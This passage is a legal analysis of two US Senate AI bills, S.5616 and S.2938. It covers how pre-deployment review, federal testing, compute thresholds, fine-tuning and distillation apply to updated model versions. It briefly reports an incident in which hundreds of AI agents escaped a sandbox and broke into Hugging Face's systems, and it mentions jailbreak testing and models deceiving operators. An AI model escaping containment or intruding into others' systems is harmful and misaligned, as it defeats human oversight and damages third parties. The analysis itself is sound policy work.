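The sponsors promised that the bill would "ensure a presumption of approval", a phrase that appears in both the Hassan announcement and Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan “Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024). The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) repeated it as one of the bill's business-friendly features. But the phrase is not in the bill, and there would be no approval to presume, because officials could prohibit a model but would never approve one.

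The bill creates no real presumption, because it doesn't instruct an undecided official which way to decide. Under the rubrics, the developer has to show convincingly that a model "has incorporated sufficient safeguards", and an official with doubts could fairly decide that it hasn't.

The bill also has no clause that treats a model as approved when the 90 days run out. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Supreme Court let the Secretary of Labor act after missing a 120-day deadline, partly because Congress had not specified any consequence for missing it. S.5616 specifies none either. The Under Secretary might therefore still be able to prohibit a model after finishing its review late, though the developer would have a decent argument against that.

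"Presumption of approval" is a reasonable description of what would usually happen. The bill authorizes $50 million for the office and lets it skip the usual civil service rules for up to 50 staff, so officials would have to choose which notices to pursue. They would report the number and outcomes of their reviews to Congress each year, but the bill does not require them to report the number of notices they let pass.

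But the phrase could mislead a developer planning an update. A license would record what the government had allowed, while a developer that heard nothing under S.5616 would have only its own notice and test results to show which version officials had taken no action against.

### An updated version, read two ways

In the earlier example, a developer fine-tunes its model on recent chemistry papers and offers the new version to the same forty university labs. Whether that version is a separate model under the bill depends mostly on how one reads the phrase "type of" model and on whether the original training computation counts again.

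If an updated version is itself a covered model, the developer has to repeat the whole evaluation and send a new notice with the results. The Under Secretary may open a review or ignore the notice, but nobody has to approve the version. Each later version goes through the same steps.

If the spring version counts as the same model the developer released in January, and officials did not prohibit that model, the developer can treat the evaluation and notice as done. It can then give the labs the new version without taking any further steps, even if the model has become much better at planning experiments.

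Some duties still apply under the second reading. The bill's definition of a developer includes a person who "fine-tunes" a covered model. Developers must follow federal standards for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) while developing and training their models, and must report on how they do it. Officials might learn about the spring update from such a report, but they would be less likely to learn that the developer had loosened a filter, because that involves no training.

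Developers would naturally prefer the second reading, but if all the versions are one model, a prohibition would presumably cover every version, including the January one that nobody had complained about. If each version is a separate model, the developer could go back to the January version while it repaired the new one.

The two readings also differ on models already on the market when the law takes effect. The Hassan announcement describes the bill as limited to models "still yet to be developed". The April framework's definition had similar wording, but the bill's does not. A model released before the law might therefore first come under it through an update, provided the updated version counts as a new model. Otherwise, its developer might never have to send a notice.

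The CFIUS law shows how the senators could have dealt with updates. It covers a foreign investor's original purchase, "any change in the rights" the investor holds that could give it control of the company, and arrangements designed to evade the law. S.5616 could similarly have covered any change to a deployed model that might increase the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risk. Officials would still have argued with developers, but at least about whether a change increased the risk rather than about the meaning of "model".

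### Rereview

Under the bill, only a developer whose model the Under Secretary has prohibited can request a "rereview." The developer of a model already in use cannot request one, and officials cannot order one, even after the model changes.

Rereviews would still often involve updated versions. A developer whose model failed because it gave too much help with nerve agents would probably retrain it or add a filter before asking again. The bill calls the rereview "another review" of the model, which slightly supports the idea that a repaired version is still the same model. The support is only slight because a developer could also resubmit an unchanged model with better evidence.

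A developer might do better to call the repaired version a new model. It would then send an ordinary notice, and the Under Secretary could decline to open a review, whereas a request for a rereview obliges officials to conduct one. The existing prohibition would not apply either, because it covered a different model. This argument would surely fail if the developer had changed only the name, but it might succeed if the developer had spent a month retraining the model.

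### Whether a developer has to wait

Section 9(a) prohibits anyone from deploying a model that the Under Secretary has already prohibited, but it does not cover a model still under review. Read literally, the bill would let a developer deploy a model the day after filing its notice, early in the 90-day review period.

S.5616 requires notice but includes no waiting period. Congress has written waiting periods into other laws, such as the *Hart-Scott-Rodino Act*, which covers large mergers and acquisitions and forbids a company to complete a purchase until both sides have filed notice and the waiting period has expired.

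Officials could still argue that developers must wait. The bill calls the process a "pre-deployment review" and applies it to a person "seeking to deploy" a model, which no longer describes a developer that has already launched it. A review would also achieve little if the public had already downloaded the weights.

These are good arguments about what the senators wanted, but they probably don't justify reading into the bill a waiting period the senators did not write. A breach of section 9(a) can lead to prison, and courts tend to read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor. The drafting is also a little too careless for an argument to rely much on single words. For instance, the appeals provision refers to a "clause (i)" that does not exist.

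A company launching an expensive new model might wait anyway, to avoid having to withdraw it a month later. It would be less willing to delay an update that closed a security hole. The lack of a waiting period is useful for such repairs, because the developer could test the new version, send the notice and release it the same day. But a developer could do the same with an update that made the model more dangerous.

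### Whether deployment is one act or continues

If the developer launches the model without waiting and the prohibition arrives three weeks later, two phrases in the bill's definition of "deploy" determine whether the developer has to withdraw it.

"An action" suggests a single event, such as a launch. If so, the prohibition would not apply to a model already in service, because the developer deployed it while that was still lawful. But "provide access" can also describe something that continues, as when a landlord provides heating all winter. On that reading, the developer deploys the model for as long as it keeps the service running, and must shut the service down once deployment is prohibited.

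For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, reading deployment as continuing seems better, since otherwise any developer could defeat a review by launching early. But if a deployment lasts from January to June, the developer can argue that a new version in March is part of it and needs no new notice. The case for a new notice is stronger if each release is a separate act. Officials would want to treat deployment as continuing when they prohibited a model, but to treat each release as separate when they asked for notices.

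The definition is also ambiguous about hosted models. It covers access "outside the custody of the developer", but when people use a chatbot over the internet, the weights stay on the developer's machines. A developer might argue that it had not deployed the chatbot. A court would be unlikely to agree, because that reading would exclude most commercial models, and the words can just as easily refer to where the users are.

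The government has since shown that it can get a hosted model withdrawn quickly. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 after the government relaxed the controls. The restored version was an update, with new safeguards that blocked some cybersecurity questions.

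Anthropic disagreed with the order but wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) asked Congress for a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and access to the courts. S.5616 would have provided part of this by giving developers an explanation and the right to appeal to the Secretary. The bill has no section on court review, though a developer could probably sue under general administrative law.

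Withdrawal is much less effective once a developer has published the weights. A prohibition might make the developer take down its download page, but it might not stop other people from posting their copies elsewhere. Section 9(a) applies to any "person", but the definition of "deploy" covers only actions by a covered developer. Someone who uploaded an unchanged copy probably would not count as a developer, though someone who fine-tuned it first might.

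### Prohibiting a version months later

The Under Secretary probably could not prohibit a version long after its release, even if the model ran entirely on the developer's servers. A prohibition requires a review, the first review requires a notice, and officials must finish that review within 90 days of accepting the notice. If a researcher found a serious weakness on day 200, the bill would give officials no clear way to start another review.

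CFIUS has broader power to open and reopen reviews than the Under Secretary would have under S.5616. It can open a review on its own initiative, and Congress told it to set up a process for finding unreported deals. It can also reopen a closed case if a party gave it false or misleading information or left out something important. Under S.5616, a developer that hid a bad test result could face fines and a lawsuit, but the bill does not expressly let the Under Secretary reopen the review.

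Officials would therefore have a strong reason to want notices for updates. A notice about the June version would give them another 90 days to act on a weakness that had been in the model since January. A cautious developer might send a notice for every substantial update. But each notice would give the government a new chance to stop the developer, so a less cautious one would have good reason to describe its updates as minor.

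### What regulations could add

Developers would run the evaluation "pursuant to" the Under Secretary's regulations under section 5(f), so those regulations are the obvious place for a rule on updates. The Under Secretary could, for example, require a new evaluation when a developer's own quick tests show that a model has become better at helping with pathogens, or when the developer first lets the model run code.

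The regulations could also provide a shorter form for small updates. The CFIUS law lets companies file a declaration, generally of no more than five pages, in place of a full notice, and the committee has 30 days to respond. A developer could use a similar form to report what it changed and which tests it repeated. The regulations should specify when the office has accepted a notice, since the 90-day period depends on that date.

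Section 8(e) separately lets the Secretary of Commerce set timelines, including for the notice. If the Secretary required notice 90 days before deployment, developers would in effect have a waiting period. The Secretary could set a much shorter one for urgent repairs, or let developers send the notice on the day of release. A deadline set some days before an event is a fairly ordinary kind of timeline, though a developer might object that the power to schedule paperwork doesn't include the power to hold back a product.

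It would be harder to use regulations to prohibit a model after the 90 days had passed. The bill ties that power to a review that follows a notice, and the Under Secretary could not simply remove that condition. The regulations might instead require a new notice whenever a developer learned that its evaluation had been wrong, which would let officials open another review. A court might accept that requirement as a way of implementing section 5, or might see it as a new power that Congress had not granted.

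Developers would have no test to run until the Under Secretary had designed the evaluation. A model released in the first year after enactment might therefore reach the public without that evaluation, and if its developer never had to evaluate an update, officials might never see any results for the model.

### Penalties and the end of the bill

Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. If the defendant had deployed an updated version, prosecutors would have to show that it was still the model the Under Secretary had prohibited and that the defendant knew this. Both could be difficult to prove after a month of retraining.

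Fines cover far more conduct, because the Under Secretary would have to fine anyone who failed to comply with any part of the law or its regulations, up to $1 million a day. The Center for AI Policy described the penalties as applying to "known violations", but only the prison sentence depends on knowledge. A developer that sincerely but wrongly believed its fine-tuned model was still the old one could therefore owe up to $90 million after 90 days. The bill sets no minimum fine, so officials could also treat an honest mistake leniently. It has no procedure for asking them beforehand whether an update needs a notice, though the regulations could easily add one.

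The Attorney General could also ask a federal court for "appropriate relief". This would be especially useful if a developer released an update without sending a notice, because the Under Secretary would have no notice to base a review on. A judge could order the developer to withdraw the update until it had run the evaluation.

The Senate never debated the bill. The day after its introduction, the Center for AI Policy acknowledged that the bill had come too late to pass, but hoped the new Congress would use it as a blueprint. The bill lapsed on January 3, 2025, the day its lead sponsor, Romney, left the Senate.

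## Taking part in federal testing: the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S.2938)

Almost nine months after S.5616 lapsed, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S.2938. The bill creates neither a licensing requirement nor a power to prohibit a model, but several press accounts described it as an approval scheme. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a model would have to meet the bill's "required safety criteria" before going to market, and that developers would pay for each day it ran "without government clearance". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) referred to "testing and approval before deployment", and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* referred to "pre-market approvals".

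The bill contains no safety criteria, and under it no one approves or clears a model. If officials did approve models, as these accounts suggest, every update would raise the question of whether the new version also needed approval.

### Testing without a pass mark

Section 4 requires developers of covered models to "participate in the program", which the Department of Energy would have to set up within 90 days of enactment. Developers must also give the Secretary of Energy the materials the Secretary requests, which could include a model's code, training data and weights. The section forbids anyone to deploy a covered model "unless that person is in compliance" with both requirements.

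Under Section 5, the department would "offer" standardized and classified tests, in which skilled testers would try to get around a model's safeguards (known as jailbreaking). It would also arrange outside assessments where feasible. Developers would get a formal report on the risks. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the report and does not require any decision to follow it.

If the tests showed that a chatbot readily helps people plan attacks on the power grid, the department would put this in its report and could recommend "containment protocols". The developer could ignore the recommendations and release the chatbot immediately, as long as it had taken part in the program and supplied what the Secretary asked for. Officials might be able to act against the release under another law, but not under S.2938.

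The sponsors described their bill more accurately than most of the press did. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, says developers would "submit product information" before deploying new technology, and does not mention approval. A memo described in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) says developers could not deploy until they complied with the program's requirements. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), MIRI supports the bill and similarly interprets it as requiring disclosure before deployment.

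Even "submit" and "disclosure" are slightly too strong, because developers have to supply materials only on request. If the Secretary never asked about a model, its developer would not have to send anything. It would still have to participate, though it is unclear what that would involve.

Dean Ball, whose draft statute distinguishes several forms of release, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason. The Secretary would have no ordinary veto, but officials could keep asking for more materials, and a developer could not lawfully launch until it had answered. The bill's only limit on these requests is that the materials must be "necessary to carry out the program", which leaves officials wide discretion. Ball's worry is therefore better founded as a prediction of delay than as a description of the department's legal powers.

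### How the bill applies to an update

The ban on deployment depends on whether the developer has complied, not on a particular version's test results. A developer might join the program in January, send in its chatbot's weights, receive a report and launch. In June, it fine-tunes the chatbot and wants to release the new version.

The developer never had a license, so it does not need a new one. The bill does not expressly require it to tell the department about the change or have the chatbot tested again. If the developer is still participating in federal testing and has answered every request, it can release the June version.

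The developer's duties continue after the release, however. The Secretary could require it to provide the June weights or details of how it trained them. The Secretary could probably also require information about some updates that leave the weights unchanged, because the list of materials includes "the interface engine or other implementation" of the model, which could well cover its system prompt, tools and filters. Officials could therefore find out that a developer had loosened a filter, but only if they asked.

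FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* described the condition differently, reporting that systems would be "sidelined" until the developer showed that "its AI product is in compliance with the program". On that reading, a changed product might have to comply again. But the test in section 4 is whether "that person" is in compliance. The section places its duties on developers, so a model cannot be in or out of compliance.

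This wording can also extend the ban far beyond one version. If the developer refused to hand over the June weights, it would be out of compliance as a company and could not lawfully deploy any other covered model, even one the department had tested thoroughly. Going back to the January chatbot would not restore compliance, because the violation is the refusal to provide the weights. Whether the developer would also have to withdraw models already in service depends on whether deployment continues for as long as people can use a model, as under S.5616. The developer could end the ban by complying with the request.

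The department's tests would be better suited to measuring an update than the evaluation in S.5616, which compares each model with a person working without AI. Because the tests would be standardized, officials could run the same ones on the January and June versions and see what had changed, though the bill does not require them to. Since the testing would be classified, customers might never learn which version the department had tested.

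A report could also go out of date even if the model is not updated. The department's methods must "match or exceed" the jailbreaking techniques it expects people to use, and those techniques improve. A chatbot that resisted every technique in January might fail in June with the same weights, but the bill sets no schedule for retesting it.

Biometric Update quotes Daniel Ho, of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, as saying that testing before deployment "is important, but it is not enough". He wanted Congress to add a system for reporting harmful events. S.2938 defines an "adverse AI incident" to include threats to critical infrastructure and a model deceiving its operators, but it does not require developers to report such incidents. If the June update caused one, officials might first learn of it from the news and then request the details.

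### Whether taking part could mean testing every version

The bill doesn't define "participate", so the department would have to decide what participation involves. It could define it as registering each new version, submitting its weights two weeks before release and making it available for tests. A developer that skipped these steps for a new version would then, in the department's view, have stopped participating, and the ban on deployment would apply.

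The department would have some good arguments for this policy. Participation is compulsory, and testing is the first activity the bill assigns to the program. The tests are supposed to produce data on "a given advanced AI system", and data from January may be inaccurate for the system people use in June. One stated purpose of the bill is to give Congress empirical evidence for later regulation, and results for versions nobody uses would be poor evidence.

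The department might not need to settle the meaning of "participate". It could send each developer a standing request for the weights and test records of every future version. The Secretary has an express power to request materials, so this would be legally safer than relying on a general duty to be tested. A developer could still argue that "on request" covers only materials that already exist, or that the weights of every minor version are not necessary to the program. The second argument would be stronger for an update that changed the chatbot's tone than for one that let it run code.

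The department has to "offer" tests, and the more sensible reading is that it must make them available and developers must take them. A developer could challenge compulsory retesting by arguing that an offer can be declined, but that argument probably goes too far, since a duty to participate would mean very little if developers could refuse all the testing.

The developer has a stronger argument about how often it must test. The bill requires the Secretary to send Congress a plan within 360 days and to update it at least once a year. It could have set a schedule for retesting models too, but it does not. The developer could therefore argue that one round of tests in January is enough participation for that chatbot unless the department makes a specific request.

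A developer could also object to how the department imposed the retesting requirement. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they impose new binding duties on companies. If the department put the requirement in a program handbook instead, a developer could ask a court to set it aside for skipping that process. Even if the department followed that process, the court might still find that S.2938 did not authorize the requirement.

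Most developers would probably comply while they sued, or first ask a judge to suspend the requirement. They could also find out what "participate" means by refusing and waiting for the government to act, but the fines would keep growing.

A lack of funding might settle the question before a court does. Coyle (2025) noted in *S 2938 Introduced* that the bill provides no new money. The program could therefore hardly test every version of every large chatbot, and officials would have to concentrate on the updates that worried them most. That policy might be sensible, but a later Secretary could drop it without anyone's approval.

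Collecting the weights for every update would also create a security problem, because the Department of Energy would have more copies to protect. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, raised the security issue in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), which criticizes a similar program in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn. The paper cites 159 successful cyber intrusions at the department between 2010 and 2014, and a July 2025 breach at a plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts for American nuclear weapons.

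This is a serious objection to storing weights at the department, but a weaker one to testing updates. The bill lets the Secretary request weights but doesn't require it, so officials could run some tests on the developer's own machines. The Foundation for American Innovation would rather leave testing to voluntary partnerships between developers and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials would then test an updated version only if its developer agreed.

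### What "substantially modifies" does

The bill comes closest to mentioning model updates in its definition of a covered developer, a person that "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered model for use in interstate or foreign commerce. S.5616 mentions fine-tuning in its corresponding definition, but "substantially modifies" is broader because a developer can modify a model without training it.

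The phrase helps determine who has duties under the bill, not when the department has to test a model again. A company that updates its own chatbot is a covered developer whether or not the update is substantial, because it designed the chatbot and presumably owns it. The phrase matters mainly when someone changes a model that another company made.

For example, a company that sells dictation software to hospitals might download a covered model whose weights are public, fine-tune it on doctors' notes, and sell the result. The company did not design the original model and probably does not own it. If the fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification, the company has to take part in the federal program before it sells the fine-tuned model. Otherwise it probably has no duties under the bill, and the hospitals may use a version that the department never sees.

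The bill does not define "substantially", which could refer to the amount of computation or to what the model can do. Training on doctors' notes would take very little computation compared with the original training, but it might greatly change what the model can do. The most worrying modification could be one that removes a model's refusals and leaves its other abilities mostly unchanged.

Given the dangers the bill lists, the effect on risk seems the best measure of a change. But the dictation company would then have to test its version to find out whether it had changed the model enough to need federal testing. The company could ask the department for its view, but officials would not have to answer, and a court might later disagree with any answer they gave.

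The definition also includes "taking steps to initiate a training run" of the model. An official could argue that fine-tuning is a training run, so the definition covers the dictation company however small its changes were. The company would reply that these words give an example of designing or modifying a model, so the word "substantially" still applies. The company's reply seems right, because the official's reading would cover almost anyone who fine-tuned a large model for sale.

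If the company is a covered developer, it might not be able to comply fully. The Secretary could request the original model's training data, which its maker may never have published, and the bill has no exception for materials a developer does not have. Officials would presumably ask the original maker instead, since it is still a covered developer. A dictation company that used the model over the internet and only wrote a new system prompt would have a better argument that it had not substantially modified the model.

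The phrase might also affect lawsuits if Congress adopted Senator Blackburn's draft. According to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, a company that deploys someone else's AI system could be liable for harm if it had substantially modified the system. A hospital whose patient was harmed would then have its own reason to argue that the fine-tuning was substantial, even if the department had never taken an interest in it.

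### A rule that needs an act of Congress

The bill expressly provides for only one rule, the Secretary's new definition of a covered model, and that rule needs a joint resolution of Congress. Like a bill, a joint resolution must pass both chambers and go to the president.

Under S.2938, the definition stays as it is unless Congress acts. This reverses the usual arrangement under the Congressional Review Act, in which an agency's rule stands if Congress doesn't pass a joint resolution to overturn it.

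The Secretary could use this procedure to deal with some updates. For example, a new definition might cover any version of a model that could help design a biological weapon, however little computation its training took. But passing a joint resolution could take months or years, while a developer can release an update in a day. Even a well-drafted definition would determine only which versions the bill covered, and would not by itself require the department to retest them.

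The 1977 law that created the Department of Energy gives the Secretary a smaller power, separate from the bill, to make procedural and administrative rules for carrying out the department's work. Such rules could probably set the forms and dates for supplying materials, including materials about updates. If the department used them to require a new test for every version, a developer would object that this was a new duty and not a matter of procedure. The Under Secretary in S.5616 would have been in a stronger position, because that bill specifically called for regulations on evaluation.

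Coyle predicted that the information requirement was "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort", and noted that nothing in the bill forbids the department to regulate. The second point has limited weight because an agency can regulate only if Congress gives it the power. But the prediction could come true without formal rules. If officials asked for the same six documents before every major update, developers would soon treat them as required.

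### Fines

A developer that breaks either duty in section 4 or deploys a model despite the ban faces a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no maximum, whereas S.5616 capped the fine at $1 million a day.

The total could be higher if a developer refused a request and kept deploying its model, because that would violate two subsections. The government might count the violations separately and seek $60 million after thirty days, but the bill does not make clear whether it could. The bill also does not specify who would impose the fine. It sets no deadline for answering a request, so the Secretary would have to set one before anyone could tell which day a violation began.

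Biometric Update wrote that the fine was high enough to hurt even the largest companies. At the minimum rate, a year of violations would cost $365 million, which the largest developers might be able to pay but the dictation company probably could not. The minimum applies even if a developer didn't know it was breaking the law, so a small company that misunderstood "substantially modifies" in good faith could be bankrupted within a month. Officials could decide not to pursue the violation, but the bill doesn't allow them to impose a smaller fine.

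Another difficulty is that the bill sets no separate date for the duties to begin. They would presumably apply from the day of enactment, although the department would have up to 90 days to create the program. Read literally, the bill would bar developers from releasing anything during that time, because they could not participate in a program that did not exist. A court would surely try to avoid that result. Senator Blackburn's draft mostly avoids the problem because, according to her office, it would generally take effect 180 days after enactment.

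### The plan for permanent oversight

Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight of covered models. The plan would have to recommend "certification procedures" and "licensing requirements", among other things. S.2938 therefore keeps Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 idea of a license, but only as a subject for the Secretary's recommendations, which Congress would not have to adopt.

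The Secretary could reasonably use the plan to propose which model updates should require a new license or test, since the plan must include strategies that account for "ongoing improvements" in what models can do. The bill does not specifically ask for such a rule. The plan must also outline continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, which might reveal that a developer was retraining a large model but would probably not reveal a new system prompt.

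The first plan might have to rely on little evidence about updates. If the department took the full 90 days to set up the program, it would have 270 days left to test models and write its recommendations. That might be long enough to see one or two major updates to a chatbot. The yearly revisions to the plan would be more useful if officials had kept testing each model as it changed.

The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The sunset clause ends the program but does not mention the duties in section 4, so the bill has the same drafting problem at the end of the program as at the beginning. The sensible reading is that developers would no longer have to participate. A model that the department had tested in the sixth year could then be updated any number of times in the eighth without this law requiring another test.

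### The sponsors' push for a vote

The bill has been with the Commerce Committee since September 2025. Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal sits on that committee, but Blackburn, who chairs one of its subcommittees, became a cosponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), she might have enough influence to get the committee to consider the bill, but opposition from the AI industry might still stop it. In mid-2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed the referral to the committee as the latest action.

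In September 2026, the sponsors wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. In the letter, which Solender obtained, they argued that "rogue AI agent swarms" had shown the danger to American computer systems and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". Two months earlier, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, and had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code.

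That incident supports the case for federal testing but also exposes a gap in the bill. The ban on deployment applies only when a developer gives someone outside the company access to a model. MIRI had already complained in 2025 that the bill did not require disclosure before developers trained models or used them internally. The Secretary might be able to request materials about a model still inside the company, because the definition of a developer includes anyone who starts a training run. But the developer would not have to volunteer anything, and an updated version could cause damage before anyone decides to release it.

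The letter had little immediate effect. Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had indicated the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election. President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, wrote that the chance of action before the election was essentially gone, though a few senators were still trying.

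Some senators were by then negotiating a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government block a release, a power S.2938 does not give it. The draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

At a Senate hearing on September 30, Blumenthal again asked colleagues to support the testing program, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use, which would cover some updates well before release. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, focused on making companies pay for the damage their agents cause. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that the hearing ended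 without agreement on what to do next.

Hawley then announced a liability bill with Senator Chris Murphy. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers could face criminal and civil liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Such a law could apply to an updated agent without anyone having to decide whether it was a new model.

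The November election gave Blumenthal's party a Senate majority of 56 to 44 from January, according to Lau and colleagues, which is four votes short of the 60 that most bills need. When Crowell & Moring discussed frontier safety bills after the election, it did not include S.2938. It did include the House's FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whether or not an update caused the risk.

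Senator Ted Cruz, the outgoing chairman of the Commerce Committee, said in November that he hoped the parties could agree on "addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. By then, S.2938 had been before his committee for more than a year.

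## When an updated version counts as a new model

The duties in both bills apply to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, so an official looking at an updated version must determine whether it exceeds that threshold. Under S.5616, the official must also determine whether it is a different model from the one the developer has already released. A version can be well above the threshold and still be the same model as its predecessor, in which case its developer may not have to do anything.

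### "A type of" model and "a particular model"

S.5616 defines a covered model as "a type of artificial intelligence model" that meets three conditions. A type usually has many members, and a Honda Civic with new brakes is still the same type of car. On this reading, the January and June versions of a chatbot are probably the same type, so the notice the developer sent in January covers both.

S.2938 applies to AI systems, each defined as "a particular model, program, or tool". "Particular" suggests a single thing rather than a kind of thing. If the June version has different weights and can run beside the January one on the same servers, it is fairly natural to call them two particular models. This wording therefore favors treating versions separately more clearly than the wording of S.5616 does.

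The best argument against treating every changed version as a new system comes from S.2938's definition of a developer, which includes a person who "substantially modifies" a covered system. That wording implies that the same system still exists after the modification. If every change produced a new system, the definition would already cover whoever made the change as a person who "produces" one, and "substantially modifies" would be redundant. Courts try to avoid readings that make a phrase redundant. Other parts of the bill also imply that a system can change and remain the same system. For example, the Secretary can ask for a system's "adjustable parameters", and the definition of superintelligence describes software that can "modify or enhance its own functions".

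This argument shows only that some changes leave a system the same. The separate-version reading is probably still better when an update changes the weights substantially. It is weaker for a new system prompt, though an official could point out that the definition includes tools and argue that a chatbot with web search is a different tool from one without it.

Officials enforcing S.5616 could counter that "a type of" may just be padding, since people often write "a type of model that" when they mean "a model that". The evaluation also has to be able to assess "model weights", and a type has no single set of weights, so a developer that tested the January weights has not tested the June ones. A judge might accept this argument after a major retraining, but it goes against the most obvious meaning of the definition.

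S.2938 has clearer wording than S.5616 on when an updated version counts as a new system, but the distinction matters less there because a developer's duties continue through an update either way. Under S.5616, the evaluation and the notice may depend on whether the updated version is new.

### Three changed models

Three invented examples show how the threshold applies once a model has changed.

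| Training | If only the latest training counts | If all the training counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26, then fine-tuning with 10^24 | 10^24: not covered | 2.01 × 10^26: covered |
| 9 × 10^25, then updates using 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25: not covered | 1.1 × 10^26: covered |
| 3 × 10^25, on a covered model's outputs | 3 × 10^25: not covered | Covered only if the other model's training counts too |

In the first example, a developer fine-tunes a very large model on court opinions. S.5616 refers to the "total quantity" of computing power, so it covers the fine-tuned version. S.2938 refers only to "a quantity", in nearly the same words as Executive Order 14110. Pistillo and Villalobos found in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) that it was unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward the order's threshold.

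S.2938 should also cover the fine-tuned version, because the weights customers use come from both rounds of training. If only the latest round counted, a developer could avoid the law by finishing with a little fine-tuning, which most developers of leading models do anyway.

But that doesn't necessarily make the version a new model. The fine-tuning added half a percent to the original computation, and a developer under S.5616 would say that this cannot have created another type. Treating each version as a separate model could also require tens of thousands of evaluations. Pistillo and Villalobos noted that the website Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models. If a model above the threshold became that popular, counting all training would put every modified version above the threshold too.

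Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training computation. They based this threshold on the smallest amount of extra training that produces a detectable improvement. In data from an earlier study of how models improve with scale, the error varied by about 1 percent, so they looked for an improvement of 2 percent. That took 14.4 percent more computation, which they rounded up to 15. Under their rule, the fine-tuning on court opinions would not count, though the model would still be covered because of its original training.

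In the second example, the model is below the threshold when the developer releases it and crosses it through later updates. The updates add about 22 percent, so they would count under the 15 percent rule. Splitting them into ten small rounds would not change this, because the rule adds the rounds together. S.5616's "total quantity" gives the same result. Under S.2938, the developer could argue that "a quantity" means the computation used in one training run, and that neither run was large enough. But the better reading is again to add the two runs together, since the updated system "was trained using" both.

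S.5616 is in one way easier to apply to a model that crosses the threshold after release, because it hardly matters whether the updated version counts as a new model. The bill defines "deploy" as providing access to a covered model, so the original release, when the model was below the threshold, was not a deployment. The developer therefore has no earlier evaluation or notice to rely on and would have to complete both before offering the updated version. Under S.2938, the developer would have to be taking part in the testing program by then, possibly for the first time.

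The phrase "a type of" could also work against developers. Suppose the company instead makes two versions of the 9 × 10^25 model, one for lawyers and one for doctors, and spends 8 × 10^24 operations on each. Each version totals 9.8 × 10^25, just under the threshold. If they belong to one type and the bill counts all the training spent on that type, the total is 1.06 × 10^26 and both are covered. Arguing that all its versions are one model could therefore hurt a developer. S.2938 avoids this problem because its definition refers to a particular model.

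### A small model with a large teacher

In the third example, a developer trains a small model on answers from a covered model that was itself trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Researchers usually call this distillation, the large model the teacher, and the small one the student. The student has its own weights, but the developer may sell it as a cheaper version of the teacher.

The student's own training used 3 × 10^25 operations, and the developer also had to run the teacher to produce the answers. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a post by the research group Epoch AI and policy staff at Google DeepMind, estimates that generating text for one model, phi-4, took about 25 percent as much computation as its pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. The post calls this share unusually high. Adding 25 percent would still bring the student only to 3.75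 × 10^25, so the student exceeds the threshold only if the teacher's own training also counts.

S.2938 gives officials a good argument for counting the computing power used to run the teacher model toward the student model's training, because it defines "computing power" to include the resources used to "deploy, and run" models. S.5616 has no similar definition. Neither bill easily covers the computing power used to train the teacher. The student most likely falls outside both bills, even if it can do nearly everything the teacher can.

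Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two ways to close this gap. A law could cover every student of a covered teacher, or it could lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, since distillation can cut the computation needed by up to about that factor. Either would cover the student here. They also warn that a developer could train a large teacher, never release it, and sell only the student. S.5616 would probably cover neither model. S.2938 would probably cover the teacher, because it applies to developers from the start of a training run, but it might not cover the student.

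### A model already "accessible to users in the United States"

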